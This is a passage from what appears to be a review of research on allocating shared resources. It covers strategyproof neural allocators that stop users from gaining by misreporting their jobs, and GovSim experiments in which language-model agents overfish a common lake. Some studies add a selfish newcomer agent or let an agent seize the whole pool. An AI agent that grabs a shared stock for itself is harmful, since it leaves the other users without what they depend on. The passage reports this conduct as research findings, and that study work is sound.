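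The team proves that the method always stays within its budgets and that reports are close to truthful most of the time. The proof assumes that users value future gains less than present ones and that their needs follow fixed probabilities. It also takes the budgets as given, so if the planner sets one higher than the stock can bear, the method will still use the full amount. Payments also favour users who can afford them, which may be unacceptable for a resource such as medical equipment, one of the paper's examples.

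### Users who game a learned allocator

Users can also try to manipulate a neural network that decides whose jobs to accept. *Strategyproof Deep Reinforcement Learning for Online Resource Allocation* (Dehghan, Stein and colleagues, 2026) studies a provider that must accept or reject each job on arrival. Users report each job's value, duration and resource needs, and the provider cannot check these reports beforehand.

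The team searched for lies that would benefit a user and, at the worst point in the training of an ordinary network, found one in 43% of the situations they checked. Requiring the network to respond sensibly to reported value, but not to duration or resources, reduced this only to 29%. By the end of training, no lie was profitable under the ordinary network, but by then it was charging users nothing.

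The remedy is to build the network so that users cannot gain by lying, much as the voltage controllers were built so that they could not learn an unstable response. With any weights, reporting a higher value never lowers the chance of acceptance, and a longer or larger job never raises it. A user whose job is accepted pays the lowest value they could have reported and still been accepted.

Suppose that threshold is 6. A user whose job is worth 8 pays 6, and would still pay 6 after claiming 20. A user whose job is worth 5 can get in by claiming 7, but then pays 6 and loses 1. Claiming a shorter duration gets the job cut off before it finishes, and the user still pays. Claiming a longer one can only raise the threshold. Truthful reporting is therefore always the best strategy, which Dehghan and colleagues prove for every possible set of weights.

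Even with this restriction, the network achieved 97.8% of an upper bound on total value in simulations with four kinds of resource, compared with 93.8% for an earlier truthful method that used a linear rule and 89.0% for first come, first served. The proof assumes that each user submits one job and cannot choose when to arrive, so it does not cover a regular customer who accepts a loss now to influence later decisions. Dai and colleagues' fixed prices are meant to limit this kind of manipulation.

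Both studies used simulated users, so they show that gaming is possible and profitable, not how common it is. *Incentives and Evidence in Learned Service Orchestration* does not fill this gap, despite its title. The incentives it discusses are those of researchers, whom reviewers reward for beating weak rules on benchmarks. It leaves interference between customers for later tests. (Its prediction that delayed measurements would hurt learned controllers more than simple rules failed in all three systems it examined, partly because the rules were weak.)

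### Language models share the lake

The lake with five users comes from GovSim, a simulation that Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Cooperate or Collapse*. It was the first platform for testing how agents based on language models share a common stock. The agents read the rules, remember earlier months and decide in words rather than learning from rewards during the game, so a failure reflects how they reason.

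Each month the five agents, all running the same model, privately choose their catches. The simulation then announces the catches, and the agents discuss them. If fewer than 5 tonnes are left, the stock collapses for good. Two other versions replace the fish with pasture and clean river water but keep the same arithmetic. Piatti and colleagues ran each version five times per model:

| Model | Runs that lasted 12 months | Average months survived | Average catch per agent |
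|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53% | 9.3 | 66 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 47% | 6.9 | 59 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 40% | 6.6 | 62 |
| Qwen 110B | 20% | 4.5 | 36 |
| GPT-4 | 7% | 3.9 | 32 |
| Eight weaker models | 0% | 1.0 to 1.8 | 20 to 24 |

Many of the weaker models caught exactly 20 tonnes per agent, which means the group emptied the lake in the first month. Even GPT-4o's agents caught little more than half of the 120 tonnes they could have had.

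Discussion reduced overuse by 21%, and most of what the agents wrote was negotiation. But their agreements were fragile. When a newcomer that pursued only its own profit joined four GPT-4o agents after three months, the share of runs that lasted the full year fell from 53% to 33%. In some of the successful runs, the others persuaded the newcomer to take less.

Piatti and colleagues attribute most failures to the agents' inability to work out the long-term effects of a catch. Agents did significantly better when prompted to imagine everyone acting as they did. But according to *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025), the prompt also gave the most that every agent could take without shrinking the stock. The improvement therefore shows that the agents would respect a limit once they knew it, which is closer to following a voluntary quota than to foresight. *Theory of Scene*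 (2026) uses a harder version with neither the hint nor any discussion, which is closer to the situation of software agents from different companies.

### What later studies add

Better reasoning does not seem to be enough to solve the problem. *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026), which studies language-model agents that overuse a shared energy supply, cites experiments from 2025 and 2026 in which stronger reasoning did not reliably lead to cooperation. Capable models sometimes failed to cooperate even when they had nothing to lose by coordinating. However, there is little evidence on the newest models. *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (August 2026) still ran GovSim with GPT-4.1, Qwen-3-32B and Llama-3.3-70B, which are well behind the best models of 2026.

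All of GovSim's agents have equal rights, but other researchers have changed who holds power. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) lets one agent seize everything left in the pool. *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (2026) has groups elect leaders, on the theory that leadership can steer discussion towards sustainable policies.

*Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) lets five agents write laws as short computer programs and vote on them. The simulation enforces whatever passes. A law can fine an agent for an excessive catch, move fish from one agent to another or expel a member. In the harshest setting, the lake cannot feed all five, so the group cannot survive on its catch unless an agent leaves.

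The agents readily wrote laws that would have saved the group, including expulsions, and then almost always voted them down. Rejecting a fair quota that would save everyone is a mistake, but refusing to expel a member is morally defensible. The researchers could also steer how willing the agents were to sacrifice themselves or others, so whoever configures such agents can influence who loses access when the stock runs short.
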